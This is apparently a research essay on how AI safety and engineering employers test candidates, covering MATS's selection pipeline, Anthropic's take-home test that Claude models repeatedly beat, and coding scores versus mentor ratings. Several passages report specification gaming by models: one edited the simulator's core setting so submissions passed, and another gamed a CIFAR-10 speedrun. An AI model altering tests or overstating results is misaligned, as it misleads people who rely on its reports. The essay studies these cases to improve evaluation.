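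The strength of this reply depends on what kind of explaining the job involves. A research engineer usually works something out first and then explains it to people they know. They much less often have to narrate half-formed thoughts to a stranger who is grading them. Behroozi similarly distinguishes the stress of deadlines from stage fright. Deadlines are part of many jobs, and an employer can test how candidates handle them by setting a time limit, but stage fright in an interview may have little to do with daily work. Some teams write code together all day, and for them a live session is closer to the job.

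A drop in performance matters for hiring only if it affects some candidates more than others, because an equal drop wouldn't change their ranking. The drop seems to be uneven, since some of the watched students in the 2020 experiment showed as little mental strain as those who worked alone, while others were badly affected. The ranking would then depend partly on how candidates react to being watched. It would be odd to select for this reaction unintentionally, though it might predict something useful. Neither study can rule that out, because neither followed anyone into a job.

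Behroozi suggests, as a hypothesis to test, letting candidates solve the problem alone and explain it afterwards. Imbue makes a smaller change, offering a take-home exercise in place of its first coding interview to people who consistently do badly in live interviews. With the faulty transformer script, a candidate could work alone for 40 minutes and then spend 15 explaining what they found. The interviewer wouldn't see the candidate's wrong turns without a screen recording, but could still ask why the loss rose after the candidate restored the mask and what they had expected to happen.

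## How the tests changed as applicants multiplied

Pair programming, work trials and carefully graded take-homes take up an experienced engineer's time for every candidate. Early safety teams could use these methods because they hired only a few people a year. Programmes that now receive thousands of applications start with filters that take less of engineers' time, and most applicants never meet an engineer.

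### Hiring for teams of six

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how two engineers joined OpenAI. In 2016, Catherine Olsson was about to leave her PhD when she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly. OpenAI offered her a trial, and she spent her afternoons and evenings building a programming interface for one of its tools. The trial went well and led to a job as a software engineer.

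Daniel Ziegler joined the safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer. Dario Amodei, who led the team, had sent him a list of key papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and told him to implement some of them. Ziegler spent six weeks doing this with a housemate. In the interviews he had to write machine-learning code quickly and get it to work, and he believes he got the job mostly because he did this well. He also says he "skated by" on some of the basics.

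His preparation closely resembled the work. The pair once lost a week to a silent bug. A term meant to keep their agent trying varied actions had no effect. When they turned it up as far as it would go and saw no change, they realised that something had disconnected it. A function in TensorFlow, the machine-learning library they were using, was not passing gradients through one of its inputs.

By November 2018 the safety team had about six members. Research engineer candidates still had to write TensorFlow code and discuss machine learning in their interviews. The team had given trials to a couple of good software engineers, who found machine learning too frustrating and decided not to continue. At the same time it opened a role for a general software engineer, who didn't need machine-learning experience, to build tools such as a website for collecting human feedback.

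Paul Christiano, a researcher on the team, had suggested judging research engineers simply by whether they could implement a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Ziegler and Olsson thought the time limit would be hard to set. Ziegler and his housemate typically needed two days to get the basics of a paper working, but more than a week when they tried to match its published performance. Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer taking a month to remove all the bugs from one algorithm. Such a task closely resembles the job, but it takes too long for an afternoon test or a 90-minute screen.

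Olsson also wrote a guide for engineers who wanted to follow her, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). According to the guide, applicants needed to be good enough at software engineering to pass a Google software engineering interview, even for roles that also required machine learning. OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the research organisation Ought were advertising engineering roles that required no machine-learning experience. DeepMind, Google AI and CHAI wanted people who had already implemented machine-learning algorithms, as did OpenAI for its other safety vacancies. The guide estimated that a software engineer who knew the basics would need at least 200 hours of practice to reach that level.

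MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that did mostly mathematical research, tested general programming and computer science. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a candidate named Arthur describes applying in 2019. He took an automated quiz from Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers for employers, then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second of which was technical. MIRI next paid him for a 14-hour programming task and flew him to California for a four-day workshop.

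MIRI did not hire Arthur. Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied beneath the account that Arthur was a good programmer and had done well on the paid task, but didn't have enough background in AI safety. Shlegeris had suspected this before the workshop but thought it was worth the risk. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, another candidate reports passing the Triplebyte quiz "particularly well" in 2020, but Shlegeris still declined to interview them. He sent a list of ways to change his mind, and the candidate worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Shlegeris was impressed, but MIRI then stopped hiring because of the pandemic. Few employers could give each of 2,000 applicants that much attention.

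In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, told readers to apply if they thought they could write a substantial pull request (a proposed code change) for a major machine-learning library. Jones chose this test because it was close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day. An applicant had to be a "great software engineer" but didn't need machine-learning experience. Jones later explained that the company had a greater shortage of people who knew numerical computing and distributed systems.

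The description was deliberately loose. Jones and other engineers had tried to define great software engineering more exactly, but their definitions left out what mattered because much of the skill is tacit. Jones meant the pull request as a test for readers to apply to themselves, and declined to discuss Anthropic's actual interviews, partly so that candidates couldn't rehearse for them.

### More applicants, and the cost of meeting them

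Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, advertised Redwood's January 2022 bootcamp in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. About 500 people applied. Redwood said this was many more than it had expected, in a message that a reader quoted beneath Jones's post. It raised the number of places from 20 to 30 and still turned away many applicants who seemed "very promising and competent".

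MATS provides the best comparison over time. Between its winter 2023–24 and summer 2026 cohorts, applications rose fivefold while places doubled. For winter 2023–24, it accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%). For summer 2026, it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

Interest in technical work may have grown somewhat less than applications did. The 2026 total includes people who applied only for policy or governance research, although 1,683 chose the empirical track, which is the closest to research engineering. The earlier process also began with demanding questions from individual mentors, which MATS expected to put some people off, so some of the growth may come from the easier first form.

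The field has grown too. Informal estimates put it at roughly 100 people in late 2021 and about 500 technical researchers in early 2024, though the two estimates probably define the field differently. The number of MATS mentors rose from just over 20 in winter 2023–24 to about 100 in 2026. None of these figures covers research engineering jobs, so they show that training programmes became harder to enter, but not how many people now compete for each job.

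Interviewing all 2,200 applicants for an hour each would take one person 55 working weeks. Split among 100 mentors, that is 22 hours each, nearly all of it spent on people who won't get an offer. Giving every applicant MIRI's two calls would take 4,400 hours. If every applicant also did MIRI's 14-hour task at an assumed rate of $50 an hour, the payments alone would exceed $1.5 million.

Automatic coding screens avoid most of this work, but they cost money. When MATS first bought CodeSignal tests, for the winter 2023–24 cohort, it could afford them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors had to read applications to decide who would take the test.

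### What a weak first filter throws away

Later stages can choose only among the people whom the first filter lets through. Suppose an employer has 2,200 applicants and wants to hire the 120 who would do the best work. A cheap test decides who advances, and every later stage is perfect. If test scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, the number of the best 120 who survive the first filter depends on the test's validity and on how many people advance:

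| Validity of the first filter | 600 advance | 1,200 advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 33 | 65 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 93 |
| 0.50 | 81 | 108 |

If the first test has a validity of 0.30, which would be respectable for a single test, the employer loses half of its best applicants before speaking to them. A better interview or a more realistic take-home can't recover applicants who have already been rejected. In practice, later stages are far from perfect, so the employer would also miss many of the 60 who remain.

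Advancing twice as many people keeps more of the best applicants in the running than raising the filter's validity from 0.30 to 0.50, even though that would be a very large improvement for a hiring test. It also means reviewing 600 more applicants. At an hour each, that comes to about 18 hours for each additional top applicant kept. This seems like a small amount of time for a permanent job, but a small team with several urgent projects may not have 600 hours to spare.

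The employer is unlikely to notice the loss unless it lets through some applicants who failed the filter. MATS did this in 2026, though not as a planned experiment.

### The MATS pipeline in summer 2026

MATS matches fellows with "streams", each led by one or more mentors. Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 cohort, MATS's tenth, was the first with a central review, and language models did much of the early reviewing.

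| Step | What happened | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose research tracks | 2,203 |
| First screen | A language model removed those clearly below a minimum standard | 1,991 |
| Scoring | A language model graded the rest against rubrics, and MATS advanced the highest scorers | 804 |
| Contact with streams | Mentors invited people to a work test or interview, or ranked them directly | 519 |
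| Ranking | At least one stream put the applicant on its ranked list | 189 |
| Offer | MATS made offers to the top-ranked applicants and put the other 63 on a waiting list | 126 |

MATS says about 600 people advanced on their scores. The total of 804 also includes people who advanced by separate routes despite lower scores.

For the empirical track, the score was a weighted sum:

composite = 0.50·RS + 0.35·TE + 0.15·SS,

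where RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution was itself a weighted sum,

TE = 0.50·MLE + 0.30·SWE + 0.20·Math,

of machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Multiplying the weights gives machine-learning engineering 17.5% of the composite, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics 7%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they chose, adjacent or distant.

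The multiplier can matter more than the technical scores. For example, two applicants might both score 6 out of 10 for research skills and 8 for soft skills. One is an excellent software engineer whose research was in a distant field, and who scores 4 for machine learning, 10 for software and 6 for mathematics. The other is a student who has worked on a relevant safety topic and scores 7, 5 and 7 in the same three subjects.

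| | Engineer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills after the multiplier | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Technical execution | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Soft skills | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Composite | 5.17 | 6.44 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the relevance of their research. The engineer loses 1.20 points to the multiplier, while raising the software score from 0 to 10 adds only 1.05. An engineer whom Anthropic would have been eager to interview in 2021 could easily fall below the cutoff. These weights may be right for a research fellowship, which has to find people who can run a project, but an employer hiring engineers should be wary of copying them.

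The engineering scores in this formula also came from a model's reading of what applicants submitted, so they partly measured how well people described their experience. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists results from a CodeSignal coding test and the test of research judgement, which MATS collected at the same stage but did not include in the composite.

According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, strong CodeSignal results gave 14 applicants a second chance to advance through a special route, and streams later ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. They ranked 11% of another 118 applicants whom MATS had added despite low composite scores.

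The composite had therefore excluded some people whom mentors wanted. The sample is too small to estimate how many, since the 95% interval for five out of 14 runs from about 13% to 65%. MATS also chose these applicants for an unusual strength, so they don't represent everyone below the cut. A fairer check would advance a few dozen rejected applicants at random, without telling mentors who they were. That would still test the composite only against mentors' choices, not against the applicants' later research.

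### Which changes volume explains

MATS is the only one of these organisations that has directly linked its tests to the number of applicants. It says it deliberately let many people through the first screen in 2026, then used the composite to reduce the pool to a size that streams could review. In winter 2023–24, it bought coding tests so that mentors would not have to assess applicants' engineering themselves.

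For other organisations, the link between rising applicant numbers and changes to the tests is an inference. In *Resources for the Redwood Research Triplebyte test*, an applicant to Redwood's second bootcamp, in 2022, mentions preparing for a required coding test. Redwood had received 500 applications for its first bootcamp, so an automatic test would have been a natural response, but the applicant doesn't say why it was required. Anthropic's 90-minute Python screen fits the same pattern, but in its fellowship advert Anthropic praises the screen for how much it reveals about candidates rather than for the time it saves.

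Some early evidence suggests that the shift from personal, realistic tests to automated, general ones wasn't simply a result of growing applicant numbers. MIRI was already using an automated quiz in 2019, though it had invited many people to apply. Shlegeris had publicly urged every software engineer in the effective altruism movement to do so if they could imagine wanting to work there. General content isn't new either, since the 80,000 Hours guide used Google's interview as its benchmark when OpenAI's safety team had six members.

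The tests may also have changed because the work did. Ziegler prepared by implementing algorithms from papers, one at a time. Three years later, Jones described experiments that depended on custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and said that safety organisations were short of people who could handle it. A team that needs such people has good reason to test general software engineering even if only twenty people apply. It might later drop the test for reasons unrelated to the number of applicants, such as AI models being able to pass it, or MATS's finding that CodeSignal scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later evaluations.

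A large employer also gains from giving the same test to applicants for different jobs. In an undated review on Glassdoor's *Anthropic Senior Security Engineer Interview Questions* page, a rejected candidate lists seven stages, beginning with a CodeSignal project to build a file system that stores values under keys. Applicants for the safety fellowship describe a similar project. If Anthropic chose the test to suit the whole company, the number of people applying to its safety teams may have had little influence on the choice.

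## How the tests changed when AI models could pass them

An automated screen or take-home task saves an employer time only if the score reflects the candidate's ability. By 2025, AI models could do much of the work in these tests. Anthropic has described its response in the most detail. Its performance engineering team has repeatedly redesigned one take-home test because new versions of Claude, the company's own model, kept beating it. The test is used to select performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster, rather than safety researchers, and it doesn't involve a hypothesis or an experiment.

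### A test built around an imaginary chip

Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, designed the test and describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026. In November 2023 Anthropic was spending far more on AI chips than before and had too few engineers to program them. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising ones than the team's usual interviews could handle, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

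Hume wanted the test to resemble the job and to give candidates many chances to show their skills, so that the result wouldn't depend on one insight. He also wanted scores to spread widely and even strong candidates to run out of time. The test required no experience of deep learning, which most performance engineers hadn't worked on. Candidates had four hours and could use AI tools, although Anthropic's general guidance tells candidates to do take-homes without AI unless it says otherwise. Hume also wanted the problem to be fun, and many people kept going past the limit because they enjoyed it.

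Candidates received a slow program to speed up on a simulated accelerator, a chip specialised for heavy calculation, that exists only as a Python program. The score was the number of clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time, that the slow program took to finish. The program moves a batch of items down a branching tree. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which accompanies a public leaderboard for the test, lists 256 items and 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps. trirpi's *anthropic performance takehome* reports that the starting program in the public version takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step.

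Most of those cycles waste the chip's capacity. The chip can load values from memory, store others and do arithmetic in a single cycle if the programmer has packed those instructions together. A good program loads values for the next group of items while it does the arithmetic on the current group. The chip also has vector instructions, which apply one operation to several items at once, and the original version had several cores that could share the work. Candidates could watch every instruction in a trace viewer. The original version also had a bug that candidates had to fix before they could start, which tested whether they would build tools to find it.

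### The evidence that it predicted good work

Hume says the test "proved predictive". His main example is one of the applicants from Twitter, who scored far above the rest and joined in early February 2024. He started optimising code immediately and found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Over the next year and a half, about 1,000 people completed the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineers. Several of the best came straight from an undergraduate degree and had little on their CVs to recommend them.

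This is an employer's impression rather than a measured result. Hume doesn't report a correlation between scores and later performance, or say how the lower-scoring hires did. He also knew the scores, which could have influenced his view of people's work. Some excellent hires would also have turned up by chance. If an employer used a worthless test to hire 40 people from such a pool, about four would still come from the best tenth of the applicants.

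An employer reading CVs would probably have rejected the new graduates, so the test seems to have added information about them. How much it added depends on how many other graduates Anthropic hired because of high scores, and how well those graduates did the job.

### Beaten by Claude Opus 4, then by Claude Opus 4.5

By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was still useful because Anthropic was looking for candidates well above the median. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 on the test, and it wrote a faster program than almost any human had written in four hours.

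A simple model shows why a model's rank matters so much when candidates may use AI. Suppose each candidate hands in their own solution or the model's, whichever is better. Everyone who is weaker than the model then gets the same score. If the test would have a validity of 0.40 with no AI, and skill follows a bell curve, its validity falls as the model improves:

| Share of candidates the model beats | Validity of the test |
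|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.09 |

A model that outscores half of the candidates does little harm to a test's usefulness, especially if the employer hires only from the top tenth. Once the model's score passes the hiring threshold, the test can no longer separate acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones. However, some people working with the model score higher than either would alone, which would preserve more of the test's value.

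The problem had far more depth than anyone could explore in four hours, so Hume first revised the test by finding where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and making that the new starting point. The new starting program takes 18,532 cycles, eight times faster than the original, according to notes released with the test (Anthropic, 2026). Hume also added features to the chip and removed the multiple cores, which Claude had already solved. He cut the time limit to two hours because finding four free hours was delaying applications by weeks.

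This second version rewarded clever optimisation more than debugging or writing a lot of code. This made sense for a performance test, but it moved the test further from the skills a research engineer needs most.

That version of the test remained useful for several months. Hume then watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 pass the hiring threshold in under an hour. The model stopped after concluding that the chip could not fetch data from memory any faster, as most people do. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around that limit. Within two hours it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4.

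Hume doesn't explain the trick, but one like it might work by letting items share fetched values. Suppose the chip can fetch two values per cycle. If each of the 4,096 steps fetches its own value, the program needs at least 2,048 cycles, however well the programmer packs the instructions. But if all 256 items start at the top of the tree, they all need the same value in the first round, and the program can fetch it once instead of 256 times. In the second round it needs only two values, so the 2,048-cycle limit no longer applies.

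Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* makes a stronger claim than Hume does, that the model scored higher than any human candidate within the two hours. According to a footnote, Anthropic got this result by running many attempts in parallel and selecting among them, which no candidate can do. The announcement also acknowledges that the test doesn't cover collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years.

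### From a realistic problem to an odd one

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume disliked the idea, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work, so he wanted candidates to have a way to stand out while using it. Other colleagues suggested accepting only candidates who did substantially better than Claude did on its own. Hume worried that candidates would spend half of their two hours reading the problem, fall behind Claude and end up just watching it.

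His colleagues still had plenty to do, but their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems were correct and simplifying Claude's code. Those skills are hard to test objectively in two hours when the candidate doesn't know the systems.

Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic. The program had to transpose a grid of data, turning its rows into columns, without causing bank conflicts, which happen when several requests reach the same bank of a chip's memory at once and have to be handled one after another. Claude built the new test in under a day, then found a solution Hume hadn't considered: rearranging the whole calculation so that the data never needed transposing. He changed the problem to rule this out. Claude got stuck at first but solved that version too when he gave it more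 time to think.

Hume blames the choice of problem. Engineers have struggled with data transposition and bank conflicts on many kinds of chip, so Claude's training data included plenty of relevant material. Hume had worked out his solution from first principles, but Claude could draw on a larger stock of other people's solutions.

For his next attempt, Hume stopped trying to make the test resemble the job and borrowed from Zachtronics puzzle games, in which players write programs for very limited machines. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, a chip holds about ten instructions and stores one or two numbers. A player who needs to store another fact may have to use the program's current line to represent it. The new test has several such puzzles, and candidates try to solve each with as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he gave it. He then wrote more, and colleagues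 less familiar with the problem than he was confirmed that they could still beat Claude.

The test provides no tools for seeing what a program is doing. Candidates can add print statements or ask an AI model to write them a debugger, and Hume wants to observe, among other things, how much effort they decide to put into such tools. He also thinks several separate puzzles may give a less noisy score than one large problem, for the same reason that several small faults make a better debugging test than one.

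There is even less evidence for the new version than for the old one. According to Hume, early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate so far. Both results are encouraging, but the original test was most useful for finding people with little past work, and a correlation with past work can't show that the new puzzles will find them too.

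Hume regrets the loss of realism. "The original worked because it resembled real work," he writes, while the replacement simulates novel work. Personnel research suggests that realism adds little to a test's validity, but puzzles that work like a reasoning test may separate highly educated applicants poorly.

### What the cycle counts show

Anthropic released the original problem as a public challenge with no time limit. The release starts from the slowest program but uses the second version's chip, so its cycle counts can be compared with that version's. The table combines Anthropic's figures with later ones from Paradigm, whose leaderboard began as a community project. A harness here is software that lets a model use much more computation on a problem than in an ordinary session.

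| Program or model | Set-up | Cycles | Cycles per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public starting program | | 147,734 | 36 |
| Second version's starting program | | 18,532 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in a harness | 2,164 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in 2 hours | 1,790 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in a harness | 1,579 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in a harness | 1,487 | 0.36 |
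| Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run | 1,378 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 0.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run | 999 | 0.24 |

At 0.24 cycles per step, the chip completes about four steps per cycle. Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs and may not repeat. Its scoring also differs slightly, since it runs each program on nine random inputs and keeps the worst result. Even so, Fable 5 took one attempt to beat the best result Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved in many hours.

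When Anthropic released the test, the fastest human solution was substantially better than 1,363 cycles. The company wouldn't say by how much, so outsiders can't tell whether 999 cycles beats it. Applicants can also get high scores with other companies' models. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, reached 1,990 cycles in three hours, not far behind the best human result in two hours.

There seem to be no published results for these later models on the newer puzzles, so it isn't clear whether the puzzles are still too hard for AI. The second version lasted only several months, and models have improved a great deal since Hume wrote the puzzles.

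On the first day of the public challenge, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. This result matters more to a safety team than the scores do. Anthropic's notes describe how it can happen without obvious cheating. The model rewrites the program to use several cores, which the simulator supports. When the program runs no faster, the model traces the cause to the number of cores being set to one and "fixes" the setting. Anthropic had disabled the extra cores deliberately. The people who submitted these programs presumably believed their scores, as the scheming team nearly believed its +0.40.

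### How other employers responded

In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) announced in October that he had stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his team at Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that he has led engineering on the Claude.ai website and the desktop version of Claude Code, which is product work, not safety research. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers, notes that people often misreport his decision as a company-wide policy.

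Rieseberg used to give candidates small challenges in real code, which he considered a "weak but useful predictor" of success. He says he stopped because Claude is now better at them than candidates are, and because the people who achieve most on his teams do so regardless of how good they are at such tests.

Neither reason is conclusive. A person's unaided score can still be informative when a model can pass the test, just as arithmetic scores remained informative about pupils after calculators arrived. The score loses its value if candidates secretly use the model, or if the skill it measures no longer matters at work. Rieseberg's observation about his own staff is evidence on whether the skill matters, but they presumably got their jobs partly by doing well in coding interviews. That would restrict the range of their scores and hide much of any link between scores and success at work.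 His view is a manager's impression, though he has watched the work change closely and could still be right.

Other managers at the company seem to be moving in the same direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had come to limit what the agents could produce.

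Jane Street, a trading firm known for demanding programming interviews, changed its interviews much less. In November 2026, it said in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* that most rounds would remain traditional coding interviews without AI. Its engineers use language models every day, but the firm isn't trying to reproduce their working conditions. It wants people with good instincts for building software and doesn't think it needs AI in the interview to find them. Over the summer, though, it began trying out rounds for university candidates that involve less coding and concentrate on software design, checking code and using models to write it. It hasn't described these rounds in detail because they are still changing.

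Google decided to let some candidates use an AI assistant in a "code comprehension" interview round from the second half of 2026. Candidates would find bugs in an existing codebase and make it faster, and interviewers would grade their "AI fluency, including prompt engineering, output validation, and debugging skills". These details come from an internal document that Business Insider saw and that Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* quotes. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) adds that the assistant is Google's own Gemini and that the pilot covers junior and mid-level roles on selected American teams.

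GitLab, which makes tools for software teams, concluded in *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* that its interviews needed to change because they mainly measured skills that AI had turned into a commodity. The interviews could no longer distinguish people with strong engineering judgement from people who could get a passable code review out of a model.

Safety programmes also differ on whether applicants can use AI in these tests. MATS's 2026 test required applicants to use an AI assistant, while Anthropic's fellowship reportedly did not allow language models in its notebook exercise.

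### Unaided skill

These employers no longer all measure the same thing. A Jane Street coding round measures what a person can do without a model. Google's pilot tests that together with skill at directing and checking a model. Some of Jane Street's trial rounds and Rieseberg's advice to junior engineers put more weight on judgement about what to build. A person could be good at one of these and poor at another, so a score is hard to interpret unless the employer knows which one it measures.

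Employers need to supervise a test if they want to measure what candidates can do without AI. Suppose 100 people take an unsupervised test that bans AI, and 20 of them secretly use a model that beats nearly everyone. If the employer interviews the top 20, almost all of them will have broken the rules. The test would then select mainly for willingness to cheat, which is a particularly bad trait in someone who will report safety results. Supervision prevents most of this, but it brings back the demands on staff time and the stress of being watched.

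Some evidence suggests that unaided skill still matters even when people write no code themselves. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 students from universities in Zurich on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program to a model and judges the result only by using it. All had taken an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming.

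Each student explored small web applications, such as a meal planner, and then prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce or extend them. The platform hid the code. One of the researchers graded every feature of the finished applications without knowing who had made them. The students also took a 12-question computer science test and a short reasoning test, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert.

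| Measure | Correlation with vibe coding | After controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning test | 0.35 | |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Together, the computer science test and the essay explained 21% of the variation in performance. The variation explained only by the computer science test was about twice that explained only by the essay. Nobody could see the code, so this difference can't have come from people reading or repairing what the model wrote. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts and specify what a program should do.

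The reasoning test was rather unreliable, so controlling for it removes only part of the effect of general reasoning. A standard correction for that noise would lower the 0.28 to about 0.20. The students were also more varied than applicants for an engineering job, with about half from engineering or technology and some from the humanities. If applicants had half the students' spread in computer science scores, the 0.39 would shrink to about 0.20.

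This gives employers a modest reason to keep a supervised test of programming or computer science, even if the job consists of instructing agents. The study isn't evidence about job performance, because it lasted under two hours and students could check their application against the original. A research engineer who asks an agent to run an experiment usually has nothing to compare the result with.

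### Skill at directing and checking a model

In the same study, a grader rated the clarity of each student's prompts, and those ratings correlated at 0.48 with the quality of the finished applications. Good writers tended to write better prompts, which statistically accounted for about half of the link between essays and performance. More frequent use of language models was associated with slightly worse performance, with a correlation of −0.26. This last result came from an exploratory analysis and its cause is unknown, but it suggests that employers shouldn't treat heavy use of AI as a sign of skill with it.

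Engineers can already produce expert code by directing a model. At the MLSys 2026 conference, SyFI (2026), a team from the University of Washington, won one track of a contest to write fast programs for AI chips. AI agents wrote every line the team submitted. The contest task was close to the work that Hume's test was meant to represent, and it had a clear score that the agents could improve by trial and error.

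Results are harder to check when a model can raise its score without doing the intended work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a machine-learning task closer to a research engineer's job. Models tried to beat the human speed record for training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Claude Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, a genuine improvement of 7.6%. It also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not, and people had to do substantial regrading to find out how much of the gain was real.

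A quick look often won't reveal such problems. A researcher at METR (2026) re-examined a model's work on a version of the video game *Slay the Spire* and found moderate faults they had missed when first scoring it. In this researcher's experience, models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, whereas first impressions of human work are more informative. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, an interviewer who spends ten minutes on a polished submission may be grading qualities that models easily produce.

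A test that merely allows candidates to use AI is a poor measure of how well they check its work, because they can accept whatever the model produces and it may happen to be correct. A better test would give the candidate finished work that contains a known problem. An employer could hand over one of those invalid performance programs, say that an agent got it down to 1,200 cycles, and ask whether to announce the result. Running a single command shows that someone has edited the test files. The interviewer would learn whether the candidate thinks to look, and what else they would check before believing the number.

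### Judgement about what to build

Choosing the right thing to build matters more when a model builds quickly, because a team can now finish a useless project before anyone questions it. *A proposal* suggests testing directly how well candidates make this choice. The candidate would get one language model that plays a customer and another that writes the code. The customer would ask for something that isn't quite what they need and leave out important constraints, so the candidate would have to ask good questions before building. Every candidate would face the same customer, much as in a structured interview. Nobody has yet published results from such an interview.

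In safety research, the equivalent is deciding what to measure. The interviewer might say that a policy team wants to know whether a model is "honest", and leave the candidate to work out what evidence would answer the question. A candidate who immediately tells an agent to run 500 factual questions would only measure what the model knows. A better candidate would ask what decision depends on the answer, then look for cases where the model knows the truth and has a reason to say something else.

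Candidates can also use AI on tests of judgement. Someone who does this exercise at home can ask a model for hypotheses, controls and likely objections, and a strong model will supply good ones. Getting this help is harder when candidates discuss their choices live, particularly if the interviewer changes the facts halfway through and asks what they would now do differently.

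## Coding scores and later performance in the MATS fellowship

Only one public dataset seems to link AI safety applicants' coding scores to their later research performance. It covers the seventh to ninth cohorts of the MATS fellowship, for which many applicants took CodeSignal's industry coding assessment. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, mentors did not later rate the higher scorers more highly.

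### An unsigned analysis

The figures come from MATS (2026), a set of web pages dated 10 May that reports 31 analyses of applicants and fellows from five cohorts. The pages have no named author and are not on MATS's website, and MATS doesn't seem to have published them elsewhere. Someone working for or with MATS almost certainly produced them, because they use application records and mentor ratings that an outsider couldn't get. Their description of the 2026 summer programme, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, also matches the *Summer 2026* page on MATS's website.

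An AI coding agent probably did much of the work on MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* Its notes on method mention a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, where users of Anthropic's Claude Code keep instructions for the agent. Outsiders can't rerun the calculations because the data are private.

A change in a data library also emptied the project's columns for rankings and CodeSignal scores without raising an error. According to MATS, the analyst found and fixed this before the main analyses and added 16 automatic checks. Smaller inconsistencies remain. For one set of regressions, the detailed page gives sample sizes of 57, 67 and 55, while the summary in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55. MATS has published measured outcomes, which almost nobody else in the field has done, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

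### Admission and mentors' ratings

The analyst first calculated how well the scores separated accepted applicants from the rest in each cohort. The calculation used actual offers for cohort 9 and a proxy for acceptance in the two earlier cohorts.

For the fellows whom mentors had rated, the analyst then calculated a rank correlation, which compares people's order on two measures. Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. The overall rating combines all four.

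| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Accepted | AUC for acceptance | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

MATS gives no intervals for the correlations, but the sample sizes are enough to estimate them. The usual method converts each correlation r to

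z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

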